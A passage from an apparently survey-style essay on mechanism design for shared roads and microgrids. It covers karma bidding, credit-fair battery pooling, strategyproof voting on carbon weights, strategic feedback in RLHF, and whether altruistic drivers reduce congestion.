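For example, suppose a bid of 3 wins nine times out of ten, a bid of 0 never wins, and 3 karma would spare a user a loss of 2 from waiting later, after discounting. Bidding 3 then leads to an expected future loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Today it avoids an expected loss of 4.5 if the user's urgency is 5, but only 0.9 if the urgency is 1. A selfish user therefore bids 3 when the trip is urgent and 0 otherwise, even though nobody checks how urgent the trip is.

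In equilibrium, no user can do better by changing their own bidding plan, and everyone's bids leave the distribution of karma unchanged from round to round. To find an equilibrium, a computer starts with a guess at the plan and works out the karma distribution and the value of each bid. It then shifts the plan towards the better bids and repeats until nothing changes. Elokda and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in their model, but not that it is unique or that users would learn to reach it.

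The scheme isn't strategyproof, since a user's best bid depends on their balance and on what others bid. Elokda and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for efficiency as long as urgent users outbid the rest, which they do at the equilibria the researchers computed.

### Results from simulations

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of these studies, simulated 200 cars meeting in pairs at intersections over 1,000 periods. Each car's urgency was 0 or 3 with equal probability. If a coin toss decides which car waits, the waiting car's urgency averages 1.5. Even a planner who knows every car's urgency can't get that average below 0.75, because both cars are urgent in a quarter of meetings.

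With a discount factor of 0.85, selfish bidding came very close to the planner's result. At discount factors above 0.4, karma also spread costs more evenly between cars than a planner who considered only urgency. At a discount factor of zero, where bids ignored the future, urgent cars bid all their karma, and the result was poor, though still better than assigning priority at random.

The 2022 study gave 200 users 1,000 meetings each. Their urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10, and they could often see an urgent day coming. Users who were short of karma bid 0 just before such a day to save up. When users gave the future a lot of weight, efficiency approached that of an all-knowing planner, and access was much more equal.

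The payment rule mattered when users cared nothing about the future. If winners paid their opponents directly, one user at a time held all the karma, and contests among the others were in effect decided by coin toss. Having winners pay into a common pot prevented this. But users with a discount factor of exactly 1, who valued the future as much as the present, were too thrifty. They bid 1 when urgent and 0 otherwise, whatever their balance, so karma no longer worked as a way of taking turns.

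### What people do with karma

In these simulations, everyone follows the equilibrium bidding strategy. To study how untrained people bid, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited 400 people online and put them in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each participant started with 9 karma and bid against a random, anonymous opponent in every round. The winner scored points equal to their urgency, and higher scores earned more real money. In half the groups, urgency was 5 or 1 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

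Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than random allocation would have given them. The median gain was 5.2% in the first set and 9.1% in the second. The ideal allocation, which always serves the more urgent person, would have gained about 33% and 50%, so people captured roughly a sixth of the possible benefit. Equilibrium bidding comes within 1% of the ideal allocation.

When participants are ranked by their gains, the top 90% did better than people at the same rank would have done under random allocation. The bottom tenth were mostly people who had stopped playing, so the software bid 0 for them. The better-performing half gained 24 to 32% on average, but the other half did only about as well as the lower half under random allocation. The most common mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake, and the worst performers bid almost the same amount however urgent their need was. Karma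 removes the advantage of being rich but gives an advantage to people who are good at bidding. Agents that bid for their users could narrow the gap between good and bad bidders if everyone's agent were equally good.

The best field evidence comes from American food banks, which bid "shares" for donated food. Winners pay their bids, and the system redistributes the shares every day according to how many clients each food bank serves. Elokda and colleagues report that participation rose and donations moved more freely. Food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when donations are scarce, as the theory predicts. However, food banks are organisations and have more time to plan a bid than a driver approaching a junction.

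### Whose urgency counts

Karma lets users choose when to go first, but those who need priority more often get little or no extra access. Elokda and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of users were highly urgent half the time and the rest a tenth of the time. The often-urgent users won 43.6% of their contests and the others 50.7%. A planner who compared everyone's urgency on one scale would have let the often-urgent users win 68% of theirs. A nurse who is on call every night would therefore get priority no more often than her neighbours, and probably slightly less often.

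Elokda and colleagues defend a separate currency on the principle that one person's urgency can't be compared with another's. They would judge a system by its *Nash welfare*, the product of all users' gains over having no scheme. If one user doubles every urgency she reports, the product doubles for every possible allocation, so the ranking of allocations stays the same and she gains nothing.

In their example, 9,000 drivers share a highway with a fifth of its capacity reserved for priority lanes. The four types of driver have the same average urgency, but one type is always moderately urgent, while the others have days of low and high urgency. A planner who minimises the sum of costs never lets the steady drivers into the priority lanes, because someone else is always more urgent. Maximising Nash welfare gives the steady drivers more of the less popular departure times, and gives the most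 desirable times mainly to drivers who are rarely but severely urgent. Karma reaches this allocation in equilibrium under certain conditions, for instance if priority is so scarce that users get it only at their own highest level of urgency.

This protects punctual people from those who are always late, but it is morally contestable. Most people would say that a woman in labour is in more of a hurry than a man who is late for a meeting, even if it is his worst day of the year. An operator can give some users a larger share of the redistributed karma, as the food banks do, but it then has to decide whose needs qualify and check their claims. That brings back the disagreement and misreporting that karma was meant to avoid.

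Users also differ in how far ahead they look. When half the users in the 2022 study had a discount factor of 0.7 and half had 0.99, the patient half accumulated much more karma and went first somewhat more often. A tax evened this out. It took 0.005 times the square of each user's balance, or 0.5 from someone with 10 karma and 2 from someone with 20, and the proceeds were shared equally among all users.

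People who come and go are a harder problem, because the basic model assumes a fixed population. A visitor who leaves tomorrow has no reason to save karma and will bid all of it. Giving karma to new accounts encourages drivers who have spent theirs to open another, but if new accounts start with none, new residents will have to yield for a while before they can go first.

The case for karma also depends on a ban on selling it, since wealthy drivers could otherwise buy priority. Such a ban is hard to enforce when winning bids go directly to opponents. Two people could arrange to meet at a quiet crossing, where one sells the other 9 karma by bidding 9 against 0. Putting winning bids into a common pot prevents this, though a rich driver could still pay others to bid low. One argument against the ban is that a poor driver might rather have £10 than a quick trip.

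Elokda and colleagues prove that if karma schemes for two kinds of infrastructure merge and the merged scheme has an equilibrium, every user does at least as well as before, because each could keep their old share of both resources. They still see a case for keeping some schemes separate. If households could spend the same karma on heating and roads, some might accept colder homes in exchange for faster trips and harm their health.

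### Credit for what users lend

Sometimes users supply the resource themselves, as when households pool their batteries. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies such pools. The systems it describes keep accounts, as karma systems do, but don't use bids. Each user contributes a fixed amount each round and reports how much they want.

Suppose three households each contribute 1 kWh every evening for three evenings. The first two want 2 kWh every evening. The third wants nothing until the last evening, when it wants 6 kWh. If the operator divides each evening's supply equally among the households that want it, the first two get 4 kWh each over the three evenings, while the third gets 1 kWh and never recovers the 2 kWh it lent on the first two evenings.

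*Credit fairness* rules this out. Lenders build up credits and borrowers build up debts, and a household's fair share is its own contribution plus its credits or minus its debts. No household may take more than its fair share while another that wants more is still below its own. On the third evening, the third household has 2 credits, so its fair share is 3 kWh, while the others are each 1 in debt and have a fair share of zero. The third household therefore gets all 3 kWh, and every household ends with 3 kWh in total.

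Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats users alike can be credit fair, strategyproof and free of waste at the same time. In their proof, three households share a pool for five rounds. The first wants 1 kWh in the first round but claims to want none, so the second borrows more and is still in debt in round five, when both want more than the pool can supply. By lying, the first household loses 1 kWh in round one but gains 0.5 in round two and 1 in round five, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5.

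Any two of the three properties are compatible:

| Rule | No waste | Strategyproof | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each round's supply equally among those who want it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone keeps their own contribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| *LendRecoup* | Yes | No | Yes |

*LendRecoup*, Zahedi and Freeman's own mechanism, first meets each user's demand up to their fair share. It then gives any surplus to users who still want more, starting with those who have received least relative to their contributions. Users can't get more in the same round by lying, so to gain from a lie they must give something up now and correctly guess what others will want later. This is risky for a household, but less so for an agent with good forecasts.

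The mechanism also guarantees honest users at least as much in total as they would get on their own. Zahedi and Freeman tested it on records of demand for computing power in a Google cluster, with 50 users and 500 rounds per simulation. No user did worse by sharing than by keeping their own resources. Under an older scheme, also called Karma but without bidding, about 36% of users did worse, though the worst-off user lost only about 4% on average. Overall welfare was almost identical under the two schemes.

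Credit fairness is measured in kilowatt-hours and doesn't account for urgency. A household that needs 1 kWh for an oxygen machine has the same claim as a neighbour who wants to top up a car. Bidding lets the first household show that its need is more urgent, but only if it has saved enough karma.

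## The view that users should choose the system's rule together

Karma lets users take turns, but neighbours can't take turns with everything they share. Households on a *microgrid*, a small local grid that can run partly on its own, may share one battery and one rule for when to pay extra for cleaner power. If the rule requires buying wind power tonight at a higher price, everyone gets cleaner electricity and a higher bill. On this view, users should set such rules themselves. Each user reports what they value, and a procedure they have all agreed on combines the reports into one rule.

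The rule is often a set of weights. *Cost-Effective Design of Grid-tied Community Microgrid* (2025) scores possible microgrids on cost, reliability, efficiency and carbon emissions, then picks the design with the best weighted total. This requires one set of weights for the whole community. In *From private to public governance* (2020), an "energy server" runs the microgrid to make the community as self-sufficient as possible. That goal suits a household that wants independence, but not one that would rather buy cheap power from the national grid.

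An operator that chooses the weights takes sides, as it does when it imposes a single ethics setting. Letting each home controller follow its own user doesn't help, because there is only one battery to buy. A vote gives everyone the rule affects a say in it, including people who couldn't afford to influence it by paying. But voters can misreport their values as easily as their urgency.

### Five households and one carbon weight

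Suppose a microgrid's rule gives carbon a weight between 0, where only cost matters, and 100, where only carbon does. Five households think the right weights are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90, and the operator takes the mean of their reports. If they all report honestly, the weight is 48.

The fourth household wants 60. If it reports 100, the mean rises to 56, which is 4 points from its ideal instead of 12. The others can respond in the same way. If the first three households report 0 and the last two report 100, the mean is 40, and this is an equilibrium. The first two want a lower weight and the last two want a higher one, but their reports are already at the limits. The third household gets the 40 it wants only by lying, because an honest report of 40 would have made the weight 48.

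If the operator uses the median (the middle report), honest reports give a weight of 40 and nobody can gain by lying. The fourth household's report of 60 is already above the median, so reporting 100 would change nothing, and reporting less than 40 would move the weight further from 60. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the first two households, and the third already has its ideal. The argument assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each household has one ideal weight and likes a weight less the further it is from that ideal in either direction.

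A household can still sway the result by misreporting under a popular compromise, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Honest reports then give 43.3, but the fourth household can raise the result to 53.3 by reporting 100.

Exaggerating a report doesn't help a household under the median rule, because the median doesn't depend on how far away the other reports are. Suppose three households want a weight of 10 and two want 90. The median is 10, and it would still be 10 if the two wanted 11 or 100. The mean would be 42 with honest reports and 40 in equilibrium, where everyone lies, so the minority would still get a compromise.

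*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) examines this effect and shows that averaging has a single equilibrium outcome, given by a median formula. For five households with equal votes, the outcome is the median of their five ideals and the numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80, which are the means that result if one, two, three or four households report 100 and the rest report 0. Averaging protects a minority that has a large enough share of the vote or that would be harmed enough by the majority's choice. An operator who cares more about compromise than honesty could therefore reasonably choose the mean, although honest households would lose influence to those that exaggerate.

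The median is also harder to use when there are several weights. Suppose three households each divide 100 points between cost, reliability and carbon.

| Household | Cost | Reliability | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The medians add up to only 60, so the operator scales them up to 33 each. If A claims to care only about cost, the median for reliability falls to 10, and scaling gives weights of 40, 20 and 40. These weights differ from A's ideal by a total of 40 points, compared with 53 when A was honest. Lying helps A again because the weights must add up to 100, so a report about reliability also affects the weight on cost.

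### What voting theory rules out

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. It applies when voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and chance plays no role. Under these conditions, the only voting rules that are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

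For example, five households choose between three microgrid designs: the cheapest, the most reliable and the greenest. The design with the most first-place votes wins. Two households vote for the cheapest and two for the greenest. The fifth likes the reliable design best and the cheapest least. If it votes honestly for the reliable design, the other two tie and a coin toss decides between them. If it votes for the greenest, that design wins outright, so the household gains by lying.

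If the first four households all rank the reliable design second, their preferences are single-peaked when the three designs are placed on a line with the reliable one in the middle. The households could then choose the median design, which would be the reliable one. But if another household joins and ranks the reliable design last because it thinks backup power is a waste of money, no ordering of the designs makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

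Gibbard later extended his analysis to voting rules that involve chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) shows that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules under which only one voter can affect the outcome and rules that always choose between the same two options. Examples include drawing one household's ballot at random, or drawing two designs at random and holding a majority vote between them. His 1978 theorem covers procedures in which people submit something other than a ranking.

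These theorems show that some voter could gain by lying in some situation, but such situations may be rare, and voters may not recognise them. A household that doesn't know how its neighbours will vote may never find a lie that helps it, though a home controller with records of past votes would have a better chance.

Payments are one way round the theorems. Suppose each household's loss, in pence, is the square of the distance between the carbon weight and its ideal. The mean then gives the lowest total loss, and VCG payments make honest reporting each household's best strategy. The fourth household pays 36 pence if it reports honestly. Reporting 100 would raise its payment to £4.84 but reduce its loss by only £1.28. However, the fifth household, which wants a weight of 90, pays £4.41 when it reports honestly. It pays the most because its ideal is furthest from those of the other households,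 even if it holds that view for the sake of people who will never use the microgrid.

### Learning values from what people do

An operator could also watch what people do instead of asking what they want. Researchers model this with *assistance games*, in which a machine acts for a person whose goals it must learn, partly from her behaviour. If it serves only her, she has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a machine that serves several people with different goals and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person then has a reason to act as if she cared about something more than she does.

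In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that such lies are easy to compute. A common learning method makes the machine's behaviour match the average of what people demonstrate. With N people, someone who wants the machine to do x should therefore demonstrate N times x, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. For the fourth household, that is 5 × 60 − (20 + 30 + 40 + 90) = 120, but the scale stops at 100, so it reports 100. Fickinger and colleagues prove that software can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated settings, so an operator can't count on lying being too difficult.

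Their solution is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. A household that runs its dishwasher at three in the morning to look green has to put up with the noise. Each person maximises

β · (value to her of her own actions) + (value to her of what the machine then does)

where β measures how much her own actions matter to her compared with the machine's. A situation is *collegial* if people get a large enough part of their rewards through their own work.

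If all values are whole numbers from 0 to M, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best strategy whenever β > M. In a single choice, a person who acts against her own preference loses at least 1, counted β times, and the machine can't give her back more than M. If values don't have to be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's favourite option and an option they like less.

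These conditions are very hard to meet in infrastructure. If values ran from 0 to 10 and every day mattered equally, the operator would have to watch households for more than ten years to set a rule for one year. If someone valued her favourite option at 10 and her second choice at 9.9, it would take more than a hundred years.

Weaker consequences still help. In a vote between three options with three voters, the share of possible preferences for which the best vote depends on what others do falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1. Another example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that they probably wouldn't have done so if Tay had learned from their work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for them.

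Even honest behaviour may reveal only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suggest letting people take turns controlling the machine and rewarding each person only for actions she hasn't chosen before, so that she also reveals her second and third choices. The method's guarantee weakens as the number of options grows.

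Behaviour can also mislead without anyone intending it to. A household may use little electricity because it is poor, not because it cares about carbon. Behaviour at home also cannot show how people think a shared battery should trade carbon against cost, so the operator still has to ask them about many shared choices.

### Feedback that trains a shared AI system

Companies that train language models have a similar problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Everyone then uses the same model, so a labeller with strong views has a reason to exaggerate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how a company collects feedback determines which preferences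 it sees.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how someone can gain by lying. The example also works for two households choosing a plan for their microgrid. The first household cares only about money, and the second only about carbon. Plan A saves 0.5 units of each, while Plan B saves 0.75 units of money and no carbon.

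| | First household's reported value | Second household's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, both honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plan B, both honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plan A, first household lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan B, first household lies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises the total picks plan A if both households are honest. If the first household claims to dislike saving carbon as much as it likes saving money, the system picks plan B, and the household gains 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also benefit the liar when the system maximises the worst-off person's welfare instead of the total.

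A single user who lies about her preferences can do far more damage than this. Suppose everyone else strongly prefers one option, while she slightly prefers another that happens to score high on a feature nobody cares about. If she claims to care enormously about that feature, her option wins and the group loses almost all the possible benefit.

Preventing such lies can also greatly reduce the total value users receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to methods that use chance to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose five people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and share a second choice worth 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total value of 4.95. Picking one person at random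 and choosing her favourite achieves a total of about 1. Voting between two options fixed in advance does no better if neither is the shared second choice. More data doesn't help, because the loss occurs even if the system has everyone's exact reported preferences.

To get round this, the paper restricts the problem and accepts a small incentive to lie. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. For each labeller, estimate from her comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature of an answer.
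2. Work out which other weights are also consistent with her comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for all the combinations of weights that the data allow.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the estimates were perfect, no labeller could gain by lying. When each labeller makes n comparisons that cover the range of possible policies well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With k labellers, the loss in total welfare has two parts, one proportional to 1/√k and the other to k/√n. Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part unchanged.

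The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as the group grows, which happens if people's views are spread evenly around the centre. If 60% of a population want a carbon weight of 10 and 40% want 90, the median stays at 10 and the mean at 42, however many people vote.

The proof also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, so labellers in effect vote separately on each one. This isn't possible with plans A and B, because the plan that saves more money saves less carbon.

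### Payments and track records

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. In the paper, a company adjusts one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a hospital. Each group reports its size and how much it values different answers. The company then maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

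Without payments, a group that values some answers more than others can gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answer, as long as that answer has some value to the group. This works whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues adapt VCG to include the penalty and prove that, for common training methods, any payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company measures each value with an error of at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misstating its preferences.

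In experiments with the Llama-2 7B language model, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but the payments always outweighed this gain. The experiments covered only these two kinds of lie and a limited set of blended models.

The main practical difficulty is that calculating a group's payment requires training another model without that group's preferences, so ten groups would require ten more training runs. Stopping these runs early saves money and preserves the incentive to be honest, but the company may have to pay some groups. Using models saved during the main training run costs nothing extra but weakens the guarantee.

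Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by giving more influence to labellers who have been right before. Each labeller states the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another. Once the company has seen what customers actually prefer, it updates her weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

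where α determines how quickly errors reduce a labeller's influence. A labeller who believes that the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. If she wants to keep as much influence as possible, she should therefore be honest.

Over time, the system's predictions become nearly as good as those of the best labeller. Its extra error per round shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Neither the average nor the median of everyone's reports achieves this. In Hao and Duan's model, using the median even encourages labellers to lie, because each wants the system to use their report and so tries to guess what the others will say.

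### Choosing one decision at a time

The impossibility results assume that people can have almost any preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask what is possible if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, such as money and carbon saved. They summarise everything an AI system does in a list of numbers called its *impact*. Each number is the amount of one feature that the system's decisions produce on average, compared with deciding by coin toss. A person's benefit is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight on that feature.

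Under a strategyproof rule, each person in effect faces a menu of possible impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and she gets the one she likes best. *Voting by issues* works this way. People vote on each decision separately, how strongly they feel doesn't count, and an extra vote for one side never makes that side less likely to win. One example is a majority vote on each decision. Another is to draw a random person for each decision and do what she would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce this lottery's average effects to any desired accuracy.

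Under certain conditions, ordinary RLHF has the same average effects as this lottery. But it isn't strategyproof, because labellers can signal a stronger preference by choosing the same answer more consistently. Suppose one of five labellers mildly prefers answer A and would honestly choose it 70% of the time. If she always chooses it, the model gives that answer 6 percentage points more often. Exaggerating always helps her, and the incentive to do so disappears only if everyone already chooses their preferred answer every time.

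Ignoring how strongly people feel can lead to bad choices. If four households slightly prefer to save the battery's charge and the fifth needs it for an oxygen machine, a majority vote leaves the fifth without power. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases, letting a randomly drawn person decide can yield an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total welfare. But in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, this method lost only a limited part of that total, because disagreements rarely took that form. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

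Under ordinary RLHF, the random-person method and even the rule that maximised total benefit, some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would have been worse off than with random answers. An operator can prevent this by maximising total benefit while guaranteeing each person a minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. This reduced the average benefit, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off. The guarantee also gives people a new reason to lie. The rule that maximises the worst-off person's benefit is a special case, and the household that pretended to dislike saving carbon could exploit such a rule.

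### What a grid or road operator could use

The impossibility results apply to grids and roads as much as to chatbots, since they concern any choice between three or more options. The possible remedies depend more on the setting. Payments are easier to calculate for a microgrid than for a language model, because working out what the battery would have done without one household means recomputing a schedule rather than retraining a model, but the objections to charging people with unusual moral views remain.

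Weighting people by their track record would work for forecasts. If households predict tomorrow's demand, the operator can compare their predictions with the meter readings and give more weight to the households that were accurate. The method can't settle disagreements about values, because no measurement can show that carbon deserves a weight of 40.

Voting on each decision separately suits choices that don't affect one another, such as whether to close a street on Sundays or buy a second battery next year. It works less well for running the battery, because power used at six isn't available at eight. Four households might vote to use the charge at six and a different four to use it at eight, but the battery can't do both. The operator could instead ask people to choose between complete schedules, but with three or more schedules the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again unless people's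 preferences are restricted.

On roads, people also respond to the rule they have chosen. If drivers vote to give buses priority, some will start taking the bus, and traffic will no longer be what it was when they voted. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the operator knows which decisions the system will face, or can estimate them, but these decisions are harder to predict if the chosen rule changes them.

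Minimum guarantees are more promising, because an operator can base them on things it can measure. It could promise that nobody's bill will be higher than without the microgrid, or that no district will lose power for more than a set number of hours. A household can't exaggerate these by misreporting its values, although it could still change how much power it uses. Within those limits, users could choose a single carbon weight by taking the median.

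Users would still have to decide who gets a vote. *A Decision-Making Framework for New Member Integration in Renewable Energy Communities* (2026) judges long-term decisions by their effects on a community's original members, even after someone new joins. That protects people who have already paid for the solar panels, but the newcomer must live with a rule that ignores her interests. A child who walks to school beside a road is in the same position when only the drivers have voted on its speed limit.

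## Whether altruistic users make traffic better or worse

An operator could let users choose their own ethics settings if altruistic drivers always shortened the average trip, but there would be a stronger case for one rule that binds everyone if a few altruists among selfish drivers could lengthen it. On Pigou's roads, altruists can only shorten the average trip.

That holds for every choice between single roads with linear delays. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied drivers who each pick one road from the same list. They proved that if a share *a* of the drivers is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

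(4 − 2a) / (3 − a)

On parallel roads where delay rises linearly with traffic, total delay is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible when no drivers are altruists and at most 1.2 times the minimum when half are. It equals the minimum when all are. *Altruistic Autonomy* (2018) also studies parallel roads, and gives a fast algorithm that lowers total delay by sending autonomous cars on longer trips if their users are willing to accept them.

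The bound assumes that drivers don't choose at random. Suppose ten drivers choose among ten identical roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If each driver takes a different road, their trips take 10 minutes in total. If everyone picks a road at random, the expected total is 19 minutes. Random choice is an equilibrium however altruistic the drivers are, because no driver can lower the expected total by favouring one road over another.

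### How altruists get stuck

Routes in a real town overlap, and a driver who changes route can affect several groups of people at once. For linear delays and drivers who are each large enough to affect traffic, Chen and colleagues cite a bound by Caragiannis and others. If every driver has the same altruism level *a*, the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 4a) / (2 + a)

This rises with altruism, from 2.5 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone is fully altruistic.

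Chen and colleagues use a game between three drivers to show that the bound is exact. In the fully altruistic version, each of three main stretches of road takes 2 minutes per driver on it, and each of three side stretches takes 1 minute per driver. Each driver can go direct, over one main and one side stretch, or take a detour over two main stretches and one side stretch. If all three go direct, nobody shares a stretch and each trip takes 3 minutes. If all three take their detours, every main stretch carries two drivers, so each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

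Suppose all three drivers are on their detours. If one switched to the direct route, her trip would take 8 minutes instead of 9, but she would add a minute to the other drivers' combined time. A full altruist therefore has no reason to switch. The same is true of the other two, so all three can remain on trips that take three times as long as necessary. Selfish drivers wouldn't get stuck on this network, because the direct route is quicker for each of them whatever the others do.

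The altruists have a better equilibrium too, in which everyone goes direct. Altruism improves the best equilibrium in general, even while it makes the worst one worse:

| Setting, with linear delays | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road each, share *a* fully altruistic: worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1 |
| One road each, everyone at level *a*: worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
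| Overlapping routes, everyone at level *a*: worst equilibrium | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3 |
| Overlapping routes, everyone at level *a*: best equilibrium | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

The numbers are upper limits on the ratio of total travel time to the lowest possible total. Both bounds for single roads fall, so the trend reverses because routes overlap, not because of how altruism is spread across the population.

Each of these numbers is a maximum over every possible network, so it can't be used to forecast traffic in a particular town. In the third row, the network that reaches the maximum changes with *a*. In the example, a main stretch takes 1 + *a* minutes per driver, so the 2.5 for selfish drivers and the 3 for altruists come from different roads. The bound could rise even if altruism improved traffic in nearly every town.

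Chen and colleagues prove a looser bound for populations with mixed altruism levels, and it depends only on the highest and lowest levels. If some drivers have level 1 and others have level 0, the bound is 7. The paper doesn't present a network that reaches this bound, so the true worst case may be much lower.

### When selfish drivers fill the space that altruists leave

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* studies how much longer trips can become when some drivers turn altruistic and others stay selfish. It assumes that no single driver can affect traffic. The worst case can occur with only three parallel roads.

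In the example with linear delays and an even split between altruists and selfish drivers, Road 1 always takes 2 hours. Road 2 takes 2x hours, where x is the share of all traffic on it. Road 3 always takes 1 hour, but half the drivers are not allowed to use it.

Suppose first that everyone is selfish. The restricted half takes road 2, which then takes an hour, and the other half takes road 3.

Now the restricted half becomes fully altruistic. On road 2, each altruistic driver counts her own hour plus another hour of delay that she adds for others. Road 1 takes her 2 hours but delays nobody, so the total is the same and she is willing to move there. As altruists leave road 2, it speeds up, and selfish drivers switch to it from road 3 until road 2 takes an hour again.

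| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | Nobody | Restricted half, 1 hour | Other half, 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Restricted half altruistic | Altruists, 2 hours | Selfish half, 1 hour | Nobody | 1.5 hours |

The altruists left road 2 to spare the other drivers there, but selfish drivers from road 3 took their place. This doubled the altruists' travel time and shortened nobody's, since the selfish drivers had been just as well off on road 3.

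The paper measures this harm with the *perversity index*. This is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium with altruists, divided by the total if those altruists were selfish instead. Here it is 1.5. A value above 1 means that altruism can do harm. If delays rise with at most the p-th power of traffic, the highest possible index is

1 + p × (share of altruists or share of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller)

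The formula holds for *series-parallel* networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. The harm is greatest when the two groups are the same size and falls to zero as either group's share does. If a tenth of the drivers are altruists, they can raise the total by at most 10% when delays grow linearly with traffic and 40% when delays grow with its fourth power. With an even split, the limits are 50% and 200%.

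The paper's title refers to the perversity index of 1.5 being higher than 4/3, the price of anarchy for selfish drivers with linear delays. This happens whenever altruists make up between a third and two thirds of the traffic. But the price of anarchy compares traffic with the best possible traffic, while the perversity index compares it with the traffic selfish drivers would produce, so the title doesn't imply that most towns would be better off if everyone were selfish.

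### Networks on which altruists never increase the total

The three-road example depends on keeping the altruists off road 3. Hill and Brown proved in 2024 that, on a series-parallel network, turning selfish drivers into full altruists never increases total travel time if two conditions hold:

- all drivers may use all the routes that anyone may use, and
- drivers may use every route that the roads physically allow.

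Both results are true, because the earlier paper's example does not meet the first condition. The later paper's title, which begins "Altruism Improves Congestion", only seems to contradict the earlier paper's title.

Hill and Brown also show that altruists can make traffic worse when only the second condition fails. In their example, two units of traffic cross a network with two stages and a bypass. Each stage has two roads, and a rule, such as a turn ban, forbids one of the four combinations. When everyone is selfish, the traffic splits between two routes and each unit takes 2 hours. When half the drivers become altruists, those drivers move to the bypass, which takes 3 hours. The selfish drivers then all take a route that combines one road from each of the two earlier routes, and they still need 2 hours. The total travel time for the two units rises from 4 hours to 5.

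Towns often break both conditions with residents-only streets, turn bans and weight limits. Users' own ethics can also break the first. If road 3 runs past a school and the altruists are the ones who refuse to drive past schools, they are in the same position as the restricted half. An operator that lets users choose both an altruism level and a list of forbidden streets may therefore cause harm on a network where altruism alone would have been safe.

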